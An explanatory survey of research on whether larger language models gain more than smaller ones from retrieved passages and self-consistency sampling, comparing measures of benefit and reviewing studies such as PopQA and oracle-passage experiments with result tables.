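# Whether larger language models make better use of retrieved text and self-consistency sampling than smaller ones

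## Retrieval, sampling and the ways to measure their benefit

A large language model is a computer program that writes text piece by piece, choosing each piece from those it calculates are likely to come next. These calculations use parameters, which are numerical weights set during training. A model's size is its number of parameters, which ranges from a few hundred million in a model that fits on a phone to hundreds of billions in one that needs a data centre. Since about 2020, developers have also helped trained models when they answer, without changing their parameters. Two common methods are to add retrieved documents to the model's input, and to generate several answers and keep the most common one.

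Larger models usually reach higher accuracy than smaller ones with either retrieved text or self-consistency sampling. Whether they also gain more from these methods depends on the task, on how much they get right without them and on how the benefit is measured.

### How the aids work

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) includes the question "Would a pear sink in water?", to which the right answer is no. This question can serve as an example throughout this section. A model given only the question must answer from its parameters alone. Its closed-book accuracy is the share of questions it answers correctly in this way, with no retrieved text.

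In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a separate program called the retriever compares the question with a collection of passages and ranks them. The system then adds the top passages to the prompt alongside the question before the model answers. In the pear example, a good search might return a passage that gives the fruit's density as about 0.6 grams per cubic centimetre, well below that of water. A poor search might return a history of pear growing. Researchers call unhelpful text a distractor, whether it is random or on a similar subject. To test how well a model uses passages separately from how well the retriever finds them, experimenters sometimes skip the search and supply an oracle passage, which should contain the answer.

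In *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) split six million Wikipedia articles into 20 million passages and searched them with two retrievers, one that matches words and one that compares numerical summaries of meaning. They gave each model between 5 and 100 passages per question.

Chain-of-thought prompting has the model write out its reasoning before its final answer, without adding outside information. Wei and colleagues gave the model a few questions with worked solutions, and it continued in the same style. For the question of whether a pear would sink in water, the worked solution gives the pear's density, states that this is less than water's, concludes that the pear would float, and then answers no.

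Self-consistency, also called majority voting, builds on this. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, describe three steps: prompt the model for a chain of thought, sample many chains instead of one, and return the most common final answer. Sampling means picking each next piece of text partly at random, according to the model's probabilities, so that the same question produces different chains. Suppose that five chains about the pear end in no, no, yes, no, yes, because two of them start from a wrong density. The vote returns "no". In symbols, if *m* samples end in the answers *a*₁ to *a*ₘ, the method returns the answer *a* that maximises

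Σᵢ 1(*a*ᵢ = *a*),

where the term 1(…) equals one if sample *i* gave that answer and zero if it did not. Wang and colleagues drew 40 samples per question in their main experiments and suggest 5 or 10 as a cheaper start that secures most of the gain. The method needs answers that a program can match against each other, such as numbers, option letters or yes and no. It also helps only on questions where the right answer is already the one the model produces most often.

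### Four measures of benefit

"Better use" of an aid can mean at least four things. In an invented example that distinguishes them, the same retrieved passages raise a small model from 20% to 50% correct and a large one from 60% to 75%.

The large model has the higher final accuracy, 75% to 50%. The small model has the larger gain, 30 points to 15, where gain is the accuracy with the aid minus the accuracy without it. The two models tie on the share of errors removed, which is the gain divided by the error rate without the aid. Per 100 questions, the aid removed 30 of the small model's 80 errors and 15 of the large model's 40, or 37.5% in both cases.

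The remaining measure is accuracy for the same amount of computation. The computation needed to process a text grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, while retrieved documents lengthen the prompt and self-consistency multiplies the output. If the large model is ten times the size of the small one, ten short answers from the small model take about as much computation as one from the large model. In the example, the small model with retrieval (50%) is still less accurate than the large model without it (60%), so the computation it saves matters only to a user who can accept 50% accuracy.

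A real experiment closely resembles the invented one. In *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier*, Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025) trained five models with the same recipe, then gave each one passages from the datasets used for training. They tested the models on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions from 57 subjects. The gains and shares of errors removed in the table below are calculated from the accuracies.

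| Parameters | Without retrieval | With retrieval | Gain (points) | Share of errors removed | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4 billion | 48.7% | 60.6% | 11.9 | 23% | 5.3 |
| 12.6 billion | 60.2% | 69.4% | 9.2 | 23% | 7.2 |
| 23.3 billion | 66.2% | 74.1% | 7.9 | 23% | 4.7 |
| 36.8 billion | 71.1% | 77.8% | 6.7 | 23% | 4.2 |
| 77.8 billion | 76.3% | 81.9% | 5.5 | 23% | 2.9 |

The gain more than halves from the smallest model to the largest, but the share of errors removed does not change. Dropping retrieved documents that overlapped with the test questions made little difference on MMLU. The last column gives a compute multiplier. To calculate it, Fang and colleagues fitted a curve to accuracy without retrieval against training compute, used it to estimate how much compute a model without retrieval would need to match each model with retrieval, and divided that by the compute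 actually used. The second-smallest model benefits most on this measure. The multiplier covers only training, so it excludes the compute needed to search and to read longer prompts.

Similar gains in accuracy can also correspond to very different reductions in errors. Wang and colleagues tested self-consistency on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems. It raised the accuracy of UL2, a model with 20 billion parameters, from 10.7% to 15.0%, and that of PaLM, which has 540 billion, from 94.7% to 99.3%. These gains of 4.3 and 4.6 points eliminated about 5% of UL2's errors and about 87% of PaLM's.

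Reporting gains as ratios can also confuse the comparison between model sizes. *NanoKnow* (Gu, Jedidi and Lin, 2026) gave oracle passages to three sizes of nanochat, a family of small open models, and judged that the smaller ones benefit more, because accuracy on one question set rose 2.4-fold at 561 million parameters, 2.1-fold at 1.9 billion and 1.9-fold at 2.2 billion. In percentage points, the gains were about 1, 26 and 25. The smallest model went from roughly 1% to 2%, and almost any gain looks large as a multiple of a number that close to zero, so the 2.4-fold rise is weak evidence that this model made the best use of its passages.

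All of these measures depend on a scoring rule and an unaided score, and experimenters have to choose how to set both. Exact match counts an answer as correct only if it equals a reference answer after minor clean-up, so a correct but wordy reply fails. Cao and colleagues instead looked for the reference answer anywhere in the reply and, if they did not find it, had three other language models vote on whether the reply was correct. For self-consistency, the natural baseline is a single chain of thought. For chain-of-thought prompting, the baseline depends on whether the experimenter asks for an answer without reasoning or forces one by writing the start of it for the model.

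The choice of score can reverse the effect of size. In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained matched models from 30 million to 3 billion parameters and scored them both by the probability they assigned to the text of the correct answer and by whether they ranked that answer above the wrong options. Retrieval improved the probability score more for smaller models but improved accuracy on multiple-choice questions more for larger ones. This is possible because a passage can make the right answer more probable without moving it above the wrong options. Singh and colleagues conclude that there is "no metric-independent answer" to the question of which models benefit most. Accuracy is the relevant score for anyone who wants correct answers, but the models in this study are tiny by current standards.

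### The retrieval balance

The gain from retrieval is the difference between two flows, and splitting it up explains a good part of the disagreement between experiments. Let *k* be closed-book accuracy. Of the questions a model gets wrong unaided, a share 1 − *k* of the total, retrieval corrects some fraction, the rescue rate. Of the questions it gets right unaided, retrieval spoils some fraction, the harm rate. Accuracy with retrieval is therefore

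*k* × (1 − harm rate) + (1 − *k*) × rescue rate.

Subtracting the closed-book accuracy *k* leaves the retrieval balance:

gain = (1 − *k*) × rescue rate − *k* × harm rate.

A larger *k* tends to reduce the gain from retrieval because it leaves fewer errors that retrieval could correct and more correct answers that it could spoil.

The invented models show that a large model can handle retrieved passages better than a small one and still gain less from them. Suppose the small model has a rescue rate of 40% and a harm rate of 10%, while the large one has a rescue rate of 45% and a harm rate of 5%. The small model gains 0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 10 = 30 points, and the large one gains 0.4 × 45 − 0.6 × 5 = 15 points. The large model would have gained 35 points if it had the small model's closed-book accuracy.

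In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, Pandey (2026) measured these quantities for real models, using exact match on questions from two public datasets. The table shows the results with ordinary search for three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5.

| Parameters | Closed-book accuracy (*k*) | Rescue rate | Harm rate | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 9.0% | 4.6% | 64.0% | −1.6 |
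| 3 billion | 13.6% | 6.2% | 53.6% | −1.9 |
| 7 billion | 18.5% | 8.0% | 51.2% | −2.9 |

Both rates improve with size, but the net loss still grows because the largest model had twice as many correct answers to lose as the smallest. If the 7-billion-parameter model had kept its rates but started from the smallest model's closed-book accuracy, it would have gained about 2.7 points. The low rescue rates are partly due to the search. Pandey's collection held about 2% of English Wikipedia, and the retriever placed a passage with the answer among its top five for only 16.3% of the questions.

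When the retrieved passages are nearly perfect, the gain from retrieval depends almost entirely on closed-book accuracy, *k*. In *RAGStress*, Yang, Ma and Du (2026) built reference articles from the MMLU test questions themselves, with the correct answers stated in them. Five systems with closed-book accuracies from 42.3% to 86.7% all scored between 98.6% and 100% with these articles. If the rescue rate is close to one and the harm rate close to zero, the gain is about 1 − *k*, so the weakest system, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, gained 56.3 points, while the strongest, Claude Sonnet 4, gained 12.7. The ranking by gain therefore largely reflects what the systems could answer beforehand and is almost no evidence of how well they read.

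However, room for improvement does not fully explain why some models benefit more than others. *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (2026) reports that, on 250 fusion research questions scored by a panel of judges, searching the literature raised the score of Google's Gemma 4 from 34.7 to 48.5, but that of OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5.4 only from 63.2 to 63.9. Gemma 4 recovered about a fifth of the marks it had been missing, and GPT-5.4 about a fiftieth. The likely reason is that the questions a strong model still gets wrong are harder, or that it gets them wrong for reasons that more reading does not fix. Comparisons of rescue rates call for the same caution, since each model's rate is based on its own set of errors.

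Smaller models can also fare worse with retrieval than larger ones. On biomedical multiple-choice questions, *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (2026) found that retrieval often lowered the accuracy of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Models with 70 or 72 billion had higher accuracy without retrieval and stayed within one or two points of it when retrieval was added.

Multiple-choice tests also need a correction for guessing. A model that guesses at random among four options scores 25%, and the balance counts those lucky guesses as knowledge. If the model guesses again after reading useless passages, its rescue rate is 25% and its harm rate is 75%, even though the passages had no effect. The rescued and harmed answers cancel out, so the net gain is correctly zero, but a reader who saw only the harm rate would think the passages had done serious damage.

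### Size and capability

How well a model performs depends on its training data and method as well as its size. Wang and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-3, both listed at 175 billion parameters. With a single chain of thought, the earlier version solved 14.6% of the school mathematics problems in the GSM8K set, and the later version solved 60.1%. Self-consistency raised the earlier version's score by 8.8 percentage points and the later version's by 17.9. If the later version had also been larger, a reader might well have attributed the whole difference to size.

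Training data alone can make a large difference between models of the same size. Fang and colleagues quote MMLU scores of 53.4% and 42.9% for two 8-billion-parameter models, each trained on a trillion tokens from a different web dataset. A model's age also matters. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Scientific Code Understanding* (2026), a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model slightly outperformed a 32-billion-parameter model, and the Qwen3.5 generation clearly beat older models of similar size.

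Comparisons within one model family, where a developer trains several sizes by much the same method on much the same data, isolate the effect of size better than comparisons across families. A small model from one company and a large one from another also differ in training data, age and instruction training, any of which could contribute to a gap in their results. Yang and colleagues add that their five systems ran behind different serving interfaces, and they advise attributing differences in results to the whole systems.

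Models in the same family can differ in more than size. Fang and colleagues trained each model on around 20 tokens per parameter, so their largest model was trained on about ten times as much text as their smallest. In Pandey's tests with oracle passages, refusals to answer made up 20% of the failures of Qwen2.5 at 1.5 billion parameters, 7% at 3 billion and 24% at 7 billion. Pandey attributes this uneven pattern to differences in how the developer tuned each model, not to size.

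## Rare facts: ten models with and without Wikipedia

Closed-book accuracy depends on the question as well as the model. Almost any language model can name the capital of France, but few can name the director of an obscure Serbian film. If extra parameters mostly add knowledge of well-known subjects, retrieval should still help large models with obscure ones. Mallen and colleagues (2022) tested this in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, using their PopQA set of about 14,000 questions.

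### Questions graded by popularity

The questions come from Wikidata, a public database that stores facts as triples of a subject, a relationship and an object. For example, one triple has the film *The White Suit* as its subject, "director" as its relationship and Lazar Ristovski as its object. Mallen and colleagues sampled triples from 16 relationships and used handwritten templates to turn them into questions, such as "Who was the director of The White Suit?" They counted a reply as correct if it contained any of the answers listed in Wikidata.

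They measured the popularity of each question's subject by its monthly Wikipedia page views. Page views are a rough substitute for how often a model's training text mentions the subject, which outsiders cannot count for GPT-3 because OpenAI has not released that text. They sampled popular subjects more heavily because a purely random draw would have included too few of them to study.

The ten models were four sizes of Meta's OPT (1.3 to 13 billion parameters), four sizes of the open GPT-Neo family (1.3 to 20 billion), and two versions of OpenAI's much larger GPT-3, davinci-002 and davinci-003. The prompts for OPT and GPT-Neo included 15 solved examples before each question, while those for GPT-3 included none, to save money. Comparisons with GPT-3 therefore reflect differences in training and prompting as well as size.

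Without retrieval, the largest GPT-Neo model answered 25% of the questions correctly and GPT-3 about 35%. Most of the improvement with size came from subjects with more than 10,000 page views a month, while accuracy on less popular subjects stayed roughly flat. On the 4,000 least popular questions, GPT-Neo scored 15% at 6 billion parameters and 16% at 20 billion, and GPT-3 davinci-003 scored 19%. Some of these correct answers are guesses, because models can often infer a person's country from their name and tend to give a common colour such as red when asked for one.

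### What one paragraph rescued and spoiled

For the retrieval tests, Mallen and colleagues searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and put only the top-ranked paragraph in the prompt. They compared the retrievers BM25, which matches words, and Contriever, which matches meaning.

With Contriever, GPT-Neo at 2.7 billion parameters outperformed GPT-3 without retrieval. Without retrieval, GPT-Neo 2.7B scored lower than the largest model in its family, which scored 25%, so it must have gained roughly 10 points or more. GPT-3 davinci-003 gained 7 points. The table divides davinci-003's results into four groups and shows how often the retrieved paragraph contained the answer in each.

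| Result for GPT-3 davinci-003 | Share of questions | Paragraph contained the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right with and without retrieval | 24% | 83% |
| Rescued by retrieval | 17% | 88% |
| Spoiled by retrieval | 10% | 14% |
| Wrong with and without retrieval | 49% | 11% |

The first and third groups add up to a closed-book accuracy of 34%. Retrieval corrected 17 of every 66 wrong answers, a rescue rate of about 26%, and made 10 of every 34 right ones wrong, a harm rate of about 29%. The retrieval balance is therefore 0.66 × 26 − 0.34 × 29, or about 7 points.

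The two columns show that retrieval did most of its harm when the retrieved paragraph lacked the answer. When the paragraph contained the answer, retrieval corrected about 74% of GPT-3's errors and made only about 7% of its correct answers wrong. When the answer was missing, retrieval corrected about 4% of the errors and made about two-thirds of the correct answers wrong. The search also found a paragraph with the answer for about 63% of the questions GPT-3 could already answer, but for only 31% of the others, where it needed more help.

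Many of the bad paragraphs were about someone or something else with the same name. Without retrieval, GPT-3 correctly named Sanjay Leela Bhansali as the director of *Black*, but it changed its answer to Noel Black, an American director, after the search returned an article about him. In a few cases, retrieval corrected a wrong answer by accident. When asked which country Pierre is in, the model answered France without retrieval. Pierre is the capital of South Dakota, but the search returned an article about an American basketball player with that surname, from which the model got "the United States".

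### Retrieving only for obscure subjects

If retrieval helps on obscure subjects and often hurts on popular ones, a system can do better by retrieving text only for the obscure ones. Mallen and colleagues called this adaptive retrieval. Their system retrieved a paragraph if the subject's popularity fell below a threshold, set separately for each relationship, and otherwise relied on what the model had stored. They chose the thresholds that gave the highest accuracy on three-quarters of the questions, tested them on the remaining quarter, and averaged the results over 100 random splits.

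The best combination used davinci-003 with Contriever for questions about less popular subjects and with passages the model wrote itself for the rest. It scored 46.5%, 5.3 points above the best system that treated every question the same way. A perfect rule for choosing between the model's unaided answer and its Contriever answer would have scored 51%, the sum of the first three groups in the table.

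Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters gained much less from adaptive retrieval, because the best thresholds made them retrieve for almost every question. They answered few questions correctly without retrieval, so skipping it prevented few errors caused by bad paragraphs. Davinci-003, however, retrieved for only 40% of questions when paired with BM25. Retrieving less often also saved money, because GPT-3's price depended on the length of the text. A thousand questions cost $0.46 without retrieval and $3.08 with Contriever, and adaptive retrieval cut the bill by about half.

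This kind of rule is easier to apply to PopQA than to ordinary questions. Every PopQA question names one subject and one of 16 known relationships, so the system can look up the subject's page views and the relationship's threshold. A question about why a bridge collapsed provides much less of this information.

### Passages written by the model itself

The self-written passages in the best system came from GenRead, a method that Yu, Iter and colleagues had published three months earlier in *Generate rather than Retrieve* (2022). The model first writes a background document for the question, then answers the question from that document, with no outside information. Yu and colleagues argue that the extra step helps because writing a document is closer to what a model does in training than answering a bare question is, so it draws out more of the knowledge stored in the parameters.

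They tested the method on a 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions. The table gives exact-match scores on three common question sets.

| Question set | Unaided | Wikipedia (Contriever) | Google search | Self-written passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 20.9% | 18.0% | 28.8% | 28.0% |
| TriviaQA | 57.5% | 51.3% | 58.8% | 59.0% |
| WebQuestions | 18.6% | 16.6% | 20.4% | 24.6% |

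Contriever lowered the score on all three sets, although it raised a closely related model's score by 7 points on PopQA. A likely explanation is the popularity of the subjects in each set. Mallen and colleagues note that popular subjects dominate sets such as Natural Questions, and a poor search can hurt a large model's accuracy most on these subjects.

On PopQA, GenRead gave smaller models little or no improvement but gave GPT-3 a sizeable one, especially davinci-003. This was the reverse of the pattern with Wikipedia passages, which makes sense because GenRead can only return what the model already stores. Even with GenRead, GPT-3 remained weak on less popular subjects. The method was also slow, taking 70 seconds per question with the 20-billion-parameter GPT-Neo.

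The small models' difficulty seems to lie in writing useful passages, because other small models answer questions well when given such passages. Yu and colleagues had the 175-billion-parameter model write ten passages per question for a 3-billion-parameter model trained to answer from documents. On TriviaQA, the smaller model scored 71.6% with these passages and 66.3% with ten from Wikipedia. On Natural Questions, it scored 45.6% with the generated passages and 50.1% with the Wikipedia ones. Yu and colleagues attribute the lower score mainly to questions whose answers change over time.

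More recent work suggests that models store many rare facts they fail to produce. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) measured separately whether 13 models had encoded a fact and whether they could recall it once encoded. For ten of the models, the gap between popular and rare facts was much larger in recall than in encoding. The exceptions were the 1-, 4- and 12-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 3. Some errors on rare facts may therefore be correctable without a search, if the model can be helped to recall what it has encoded.

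### Rare facts in newer models

Mallen and colleagues expected that models of any practical size would know little about the least popular subjects. Later studies support their finding that larger models learn common facts first, but the largest models now know far more rare facts than GPT-3 did.

*LMEnt* (2025) used a more direct measure than page views. It trained small models on Wikipedia, so it could count how many pieces of training text mentioned both the subject and the answer of a PopQA question. Larger models improved mainly on questions whose subject and answer often appeared together.

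*Predictable Confabulations* (2026) fits an S-shaped curve to how well 16 models from four families recall scholarly references. The horizontal axis combines the logarithm of model size with how well the training data cover the topic. At the low end, models invent plausible references. Recall then climbs steadily before it levels off. The nearly flat results on PopQA's least popular questions could mean that all the models of 2022 were still near the bottom of such a curve for those subjects.

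Results from a much wider range of sizes give some support to this reading. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on questions in seven tiers of obscurity. A tenfold increase in size added about 7 percentage points in the easiest tier, 30 in the fourth and 2 in the most obscure. The test's design partly produces this pattern, because Li assigned questions to tiers according to which of six increasingly capable models could answer them. Still, on the second most obscure tier, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 67%, against 16.5% for the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek V4 Pro without extended reasoning. OpenAI does not disclose GPT-5.5's size, so we cannot attribute the gap to size alone. In the most obscure tier, the best models reached only 22 to 28%, partly through lucky guesses.

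Newer training methods have not made up for small size on these questions. Across 100 open models released between 2023 and 2026, Li found that accuracy at a given size rose by only 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A small model from 2026 may reason far better than one from 2023, but it probably needs retrieval about as much for rare facts.

### Which sizes gained most in later tests

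Dai, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SePer*, also used PopQA, testing three sizes of Meta's Llama 2. Their score estimates the probability that a model gives to the correct answer. They sample ten replies, use a separate model to judge which ones match the reference answer in meaning, and add up the probabilities of the matching replies. The table shows how much this score rises with passages from E5, their strongest retriever on PopQA. The unaided scores and shares are calculated from their figures.

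| Parameters | Unaided score | Gain, 1 passage | Gain, 5 passages | Gain, 10 passages | Share of shortfall removed, 1 passage | Share of shortfall removed, 10 passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 27.1 | 20.3 | 24.1 | 24.1 | 28% | 33% |
| 13 billion | 28.4 | 18.2 | 24.4 | 25.1 | 25% | 35% |
| 70 billion | 35.7 | 12.8 | 21.4 | 23.3 | 20% | 36% |

Dai and colleagues conclude that medium-sized models benefit most, perhaps because they know less than large models and use passages better than small ones. On PopQA, the 13-billion-parameter model did gain most with five or ten E5 passages, but its gain exceeded the smallest model's by a point or less. With one passage, the smallest model gained most. The number of passages made more difference for the largest model, whose gain nearly doubled between one and ten. A poor single passage could also lower its score more. With one BM25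 passage, the 70-billion-parameter model lost 5.7 points, while the smallest gained 1.6.

In 2WikiMultihopQA, another of their question sets, answers combine facts from several articles. The smallest and largest models scored almost the same without passages, about 36, so comparing their gains comes close to separating the use of passages from prior knowledge. With ten E5 passages, the smallest model gained 3.9 points and the largest gained 10.0. The larger model therefore made better use of the same text, at least on questions that required it to connect several passages.

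In some 2026 studies the smallest models gained most, though on tasks that differ from recalling rare facts. In *RAGing Against Misogyny*, Crescenzi, Muti and colleagues (2026) asked Llama models whether online comments were implicitly misogynistic. With Wikipedia passages, a 1-billion-parameter model recognised 94.9% of the Italian comments, up from 75.4% without them. However, every comment in the test was misogynistic, so a model that always answered yes would have scored 100%. On English comments, the same model scored 94.6% with a slang dictionary and 94.4% without one.

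*Retrieval-Augmented Generation in LLMs for Mental Health* (Gupta, Surolia and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gain. The researchers work for Wysa, which runs a mental-health chatbot, and tested whether six models could sort 1,680 messages into categories such as panic attack, child abuse and no risk. The retrieved text was similar messages that clinicians had already labelled. The rescue and harm rates below are calculated from the paper's counts.

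| Model | Unaided | With retrieval | Rescue rate | Harm rate | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 48.3% | 72.7% | 62% | 15% | 24.5 |
| o4-mini | 71.4% | 79.2% | 44% | 7% | 7.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 76.1% | 82.6% | 46% | 6% | 6.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.0% | 77.0% | 46% | 14% | −1.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.1% | 82.0% | 42% | 7% | 3.9 |
| GPT-5 mini | 78.5% | 80.1% | 31% | 7% | 1.6 |

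GPT-4.1 nano, OpenAI's lightest model in the test, had the most room to improve with the examples. Without them, it recognised only 4 of 148 messages about child abuse and classed nearly all the rest as harmless. With them, it recognised 74. Most of its advantage came from this low starting point, since it would still have gained about 21 points with Claude Sonnet 4's rescue and harm rates.

Gupta and colleagues interpret the results as showing that retrieval helps smaller models most, but the developers have not published these models' sizes. GPT-5 mini is also a lightweight model, yet it had the highest accuracy without retrieval and gained little from it. The two Gemini models had almost the same accuracy without retrieval and similar rescue rates, but the larger Pro version lost about twice as many of its correct answers when given retrieved text, mainly because it began to flag harmless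 messages as risky.

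## When the passage is known to contain the answer

In the PopQA experiment, most of the harm from retrieval occurred when the retrieved paragraph lacked the answer. Oracle passages, which are known to contain the answer, should remove that problem, so that any remaining errors come from how the model reads the text. Two studies that used oracle passages reached opposite conclusions about small models. In one, a model with 7 billion parameters corrected only 14.6% of its errors when given these passages, while in the other, a model with about 60 million parameters answered 78.1% of the questions correctly.

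### Two experiments with oracle passages

The low figure comes from Pandey, who took 500 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, and 500 from HotpotQA, whose questions often combine facts from two Wikipedia articles. For each question, Pandey searched a collection of 500,000 Wikipedia passages, each 100 words long, for one containing a reference answer, and placed it first among the passages given to the model. The collection contained such a passage for 756 of the 1,000 questions. The table shows the results on those 756 questions for SmolLM2, the smallest model, and three sizes of Qwen2.5. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

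| Parameters | Closed-book accuracy | Rescue rate | Harm rate | Gain (points) | Accuracy with oracle passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 360 million | 1.3% | 0.0% | 100.0% | −1.3 | 0.0% |
| 1.5 billion | 9.0% | 10.0% | 57.0% | 4.0 | 13.0% |
| 3 billion | 13.6% | 12.8% | 45.6% | 4.9 | 18.5% |
| 7 billion | 18.5% | 14.6% | 41.6% | 4.2 | 22.7% |

Even when the passage contained the answer, retrieval raised the largest model's accuracy by only 4.2 points, compared with a loss of about 3 points with ordinary search. The model corrected 14.6% of the answers it had got wrong without retrieval, but it lost 41.6% of those it had got right, which were 18.5% of the total. Both rates improved with model size, but the net gain barely changed.

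Pandey concludes that models of this size fail mainly because they don't use the text they are given, and that better search would help them little. The errors seem to support this. In 61% to 73% of the Qwen models' failures, the reply had no meaningful overlap with the passage, which Pandey interprets as the model ignoring it. Extrapolating from the trend, Pandey suggests that a model may need more than 7 billion parameters to answer over half of such questions correctly.

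In *Retrieval Helps or Hurts?*, Maekawa, Iso and colleagues (2024) built their questions and passages together. They extracted facts from the opening sections of Wikipedia articles, such as where a novelist went to university. For each fact, they collected passages that mentioned both the subject and the answer, then used a program that tests whether one text implies another to select the passage that best supported the fact. GPT-3.5 wrote a question and tried to answer it from the passage. If it failed, it revised the question, for up to three rounds. Human annotators rewrote the 743 questions, out of 14,837, that still failed this check. The passages averaged only 214 characters, or about two sentences.

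Oracle passages raised the accuracy of all ten models tested, from Google's Flan-T5-small (about 60 million parameters) to GPT-4. Flan-T5-small reached 78.1%, and larger models did better. GPT-3.5 probably scored about 93%, since on 93.1% of questions it was right when the passage contained the answer and wrong when it didn't. But it had an advantage, because most questions entered the set only after GPT-3.5 had answered them from the passage.

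The smaller models tended to pick a name that appeared near the question's words in the passage. One passage described Susanna Wesley as the daughter of Samuel Annesley and Mary White, and the mother of John and Charles Wesley. When asked for the mother of Charles Wesley, Flan-T5-small answered "Mary White".

With ordinary search, a single passage raised the accuracy of small and medium-sized models by up to 49.2 points, but it helped Llama 2 and the GPT models less and sometimes lowered their scores. As on PopQA, a bad passage often led the larger models to miss questions they could answer correctly without it. GPT-3.5, for example, changed its answer for George H. W. Bush's university from Yale to Texas A&M after the search returned a passage about his presidential library there. The GPT models also lost marks when they replied that the passage did not contain the information. Maekawa and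 colleagues conclude that small models' errors with retrieval come mainly from the search, which is the opposite of Pandey's conclusion.

### What the oracle passages guaranteed

The two studies chose their oracle passages by very different rules. In Pandey's experiment, a passage had to contain the reference answer but did not have to answer the question. For one question, which asked what country the Jutland Peninsula is in, any passage containing "Denmark" would qualify, even one about a Danish footballer. Pandey acknowledges that some passages may mention the answer only incidentally.

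The paper's figures suggest that such coincidences were common, although this is an inference. The collection held about 2% of English Wikipedia, selected in effect at random, so the article behind any given question had about a 2% chance of being included. Other articles often repeat the same fact, but it would be surprising if they did so for 75.6% of the questions.

The search results support the same conclusion. The best retriever placed a passage containing the answer in its top 20 for 34.4% of the 1,000 questions. (Pandey's overall figures, 22.9% for the top 20 and 16.3% for the top five, are lower because they include PopQA questions, for which the search found no answers.) So for more than half of the 756 questions with an oracle passage, the retriever's top 20 did not include a passage containing the answer. A weak retriever could miss some useful passages, but a good one would also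 leave out passages that contain the answer only by coincidence.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that three in ten oracle passages really answered the question and the rest gave no help. The 7-billion-parameter model's rescue rate of 14.6% would then mean that it had correctly used about half of the passages that could help it.

Coincidental matches would also explain some of the errors. A reply unrelated to the passage is less surprising if the passage is off the subject. In another case, the 3-billion-parameter model replied that it could not determine from the context who wrote the music for *The Phantom of the Opera*. Pandey counted this as a failure because the passage contained Andrew Lloyd Webber's name, but the reply would be correct if the passage mentioned him without saying he wrote the music.

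The same explanation could account for the harm rates. For the models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, oracle passages turned nearly as many correct answers into wrong ones as ordinary search results did, and the differences could be due to chance. Pandey infers that adding text does the damage, whatever its quality. But the rates would also be similar if many of the oracle passages were no more relevant than the search results.

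Other researchers have measured how often a passage contains the answer string without supporting the answer. *Evidentiality-guided Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2021) describes a manual check of 20 Natural Questions items for which a top-three search result contained the answer. In 30% of them, the matching passages gave no evidence for it. In *Sufficient Context* (2024), Joren, Zhang and colleagues compared string matching with human judgements on 115 questions and their accompanying texts. Of the texts that contained the answer string, 87% had enough information to answer the question. String matching therefore works fairly well on text already chosen for its relevance. It probably works less well when a program searches half a million passages for a common name or a year.

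Two of Pandey's checks suggest that coincidence is not the whole explanation. Removing the lowest-scoring 15% of oracle passages changed accuracy by at most one percentage point. In a pilot test with ordinary search, on questions where the search had found the answer string, the 3-billion-parameter model also scored lower with the passages (27.1%) than without them (37.1%). A prompt that let the model ignore the passages barely helped. Coincidental matches should have been less common in this test because the retriever had ranked the passages as relevant. However, judging by the percentages, there were only about 70 such questions, so the difference is about seven answers.

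### Scoring, questions and training

Pandey also scored more strictly, counting only exact matches, while Maekawa and colleagues accepted any reply that contained a reference answer. Accepting correct answers in the wrong format would raise the rescue rate of Pandey's 7-billion-parameter model from 14.6% to about 21%.

Even that rule can miss many correct replies. On questions from MuSiQue, a set that requires combining several facts, Joren and colleagues found a reference answer in 60.1% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's replies when the supplied text was sufficient. A language model acting as judge accepted 83.4% as correct. String matching had rejected replies such as "August 13, 1896" because the reference answer was "13 August 1896".

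The questions also differed in difficulty. Maekawa's team wrote questions that asked for one fact from a short passage. A HotpotQA question may need facts from two articles, and Pandey's method guaranteed only a passage containing the final answer. This difference may not explain the low scores, because the 7-billion-parameter model had a higher rescue rate on HotpotQA (16.9%) than on Natural Questions (12.5%).

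To save memory, Pandey stored each parameter of the four models in 4 bits, which can reduce accuracy. As a check, Pandey ran the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 at 16 bits. Its score also fell with ordinary search, from 24.0% to 17.5% with the best retriever. Pandey did not give Llama any oracle passages, so this check cannot show whether compression affected how well the other models read them.

Training probably matters more. Google trained Flan-T5 on a large mixture of tasks that included answering questions from passages, which may explain how such a small model scored so well. The French company PleIAs trained two small models, with 350 million and 1 billion parameters, specifically to work with retrieved sources. In *Even Small Reasoners Should Quote Their Sources*, Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) report that these models outperformed other models below 4 billion parameters on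 HotpotQA and a similar set of questions, and describe them as competitive with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. The company was testing its own models, but the results make it hard to attribute the 0% score of SmolLM2, which has 360 million parameters, to size alone.

The Qwen models did much better in other experiments. *Relevance to Utility* (2025) reports that the versions with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters both scored 37.2% by exact match on HotpotQA with ordinary retrieved passages. In Pandey's test, the 1.5-billion-parameter version scored only 13.0% across both question sets, even with oracle passages.

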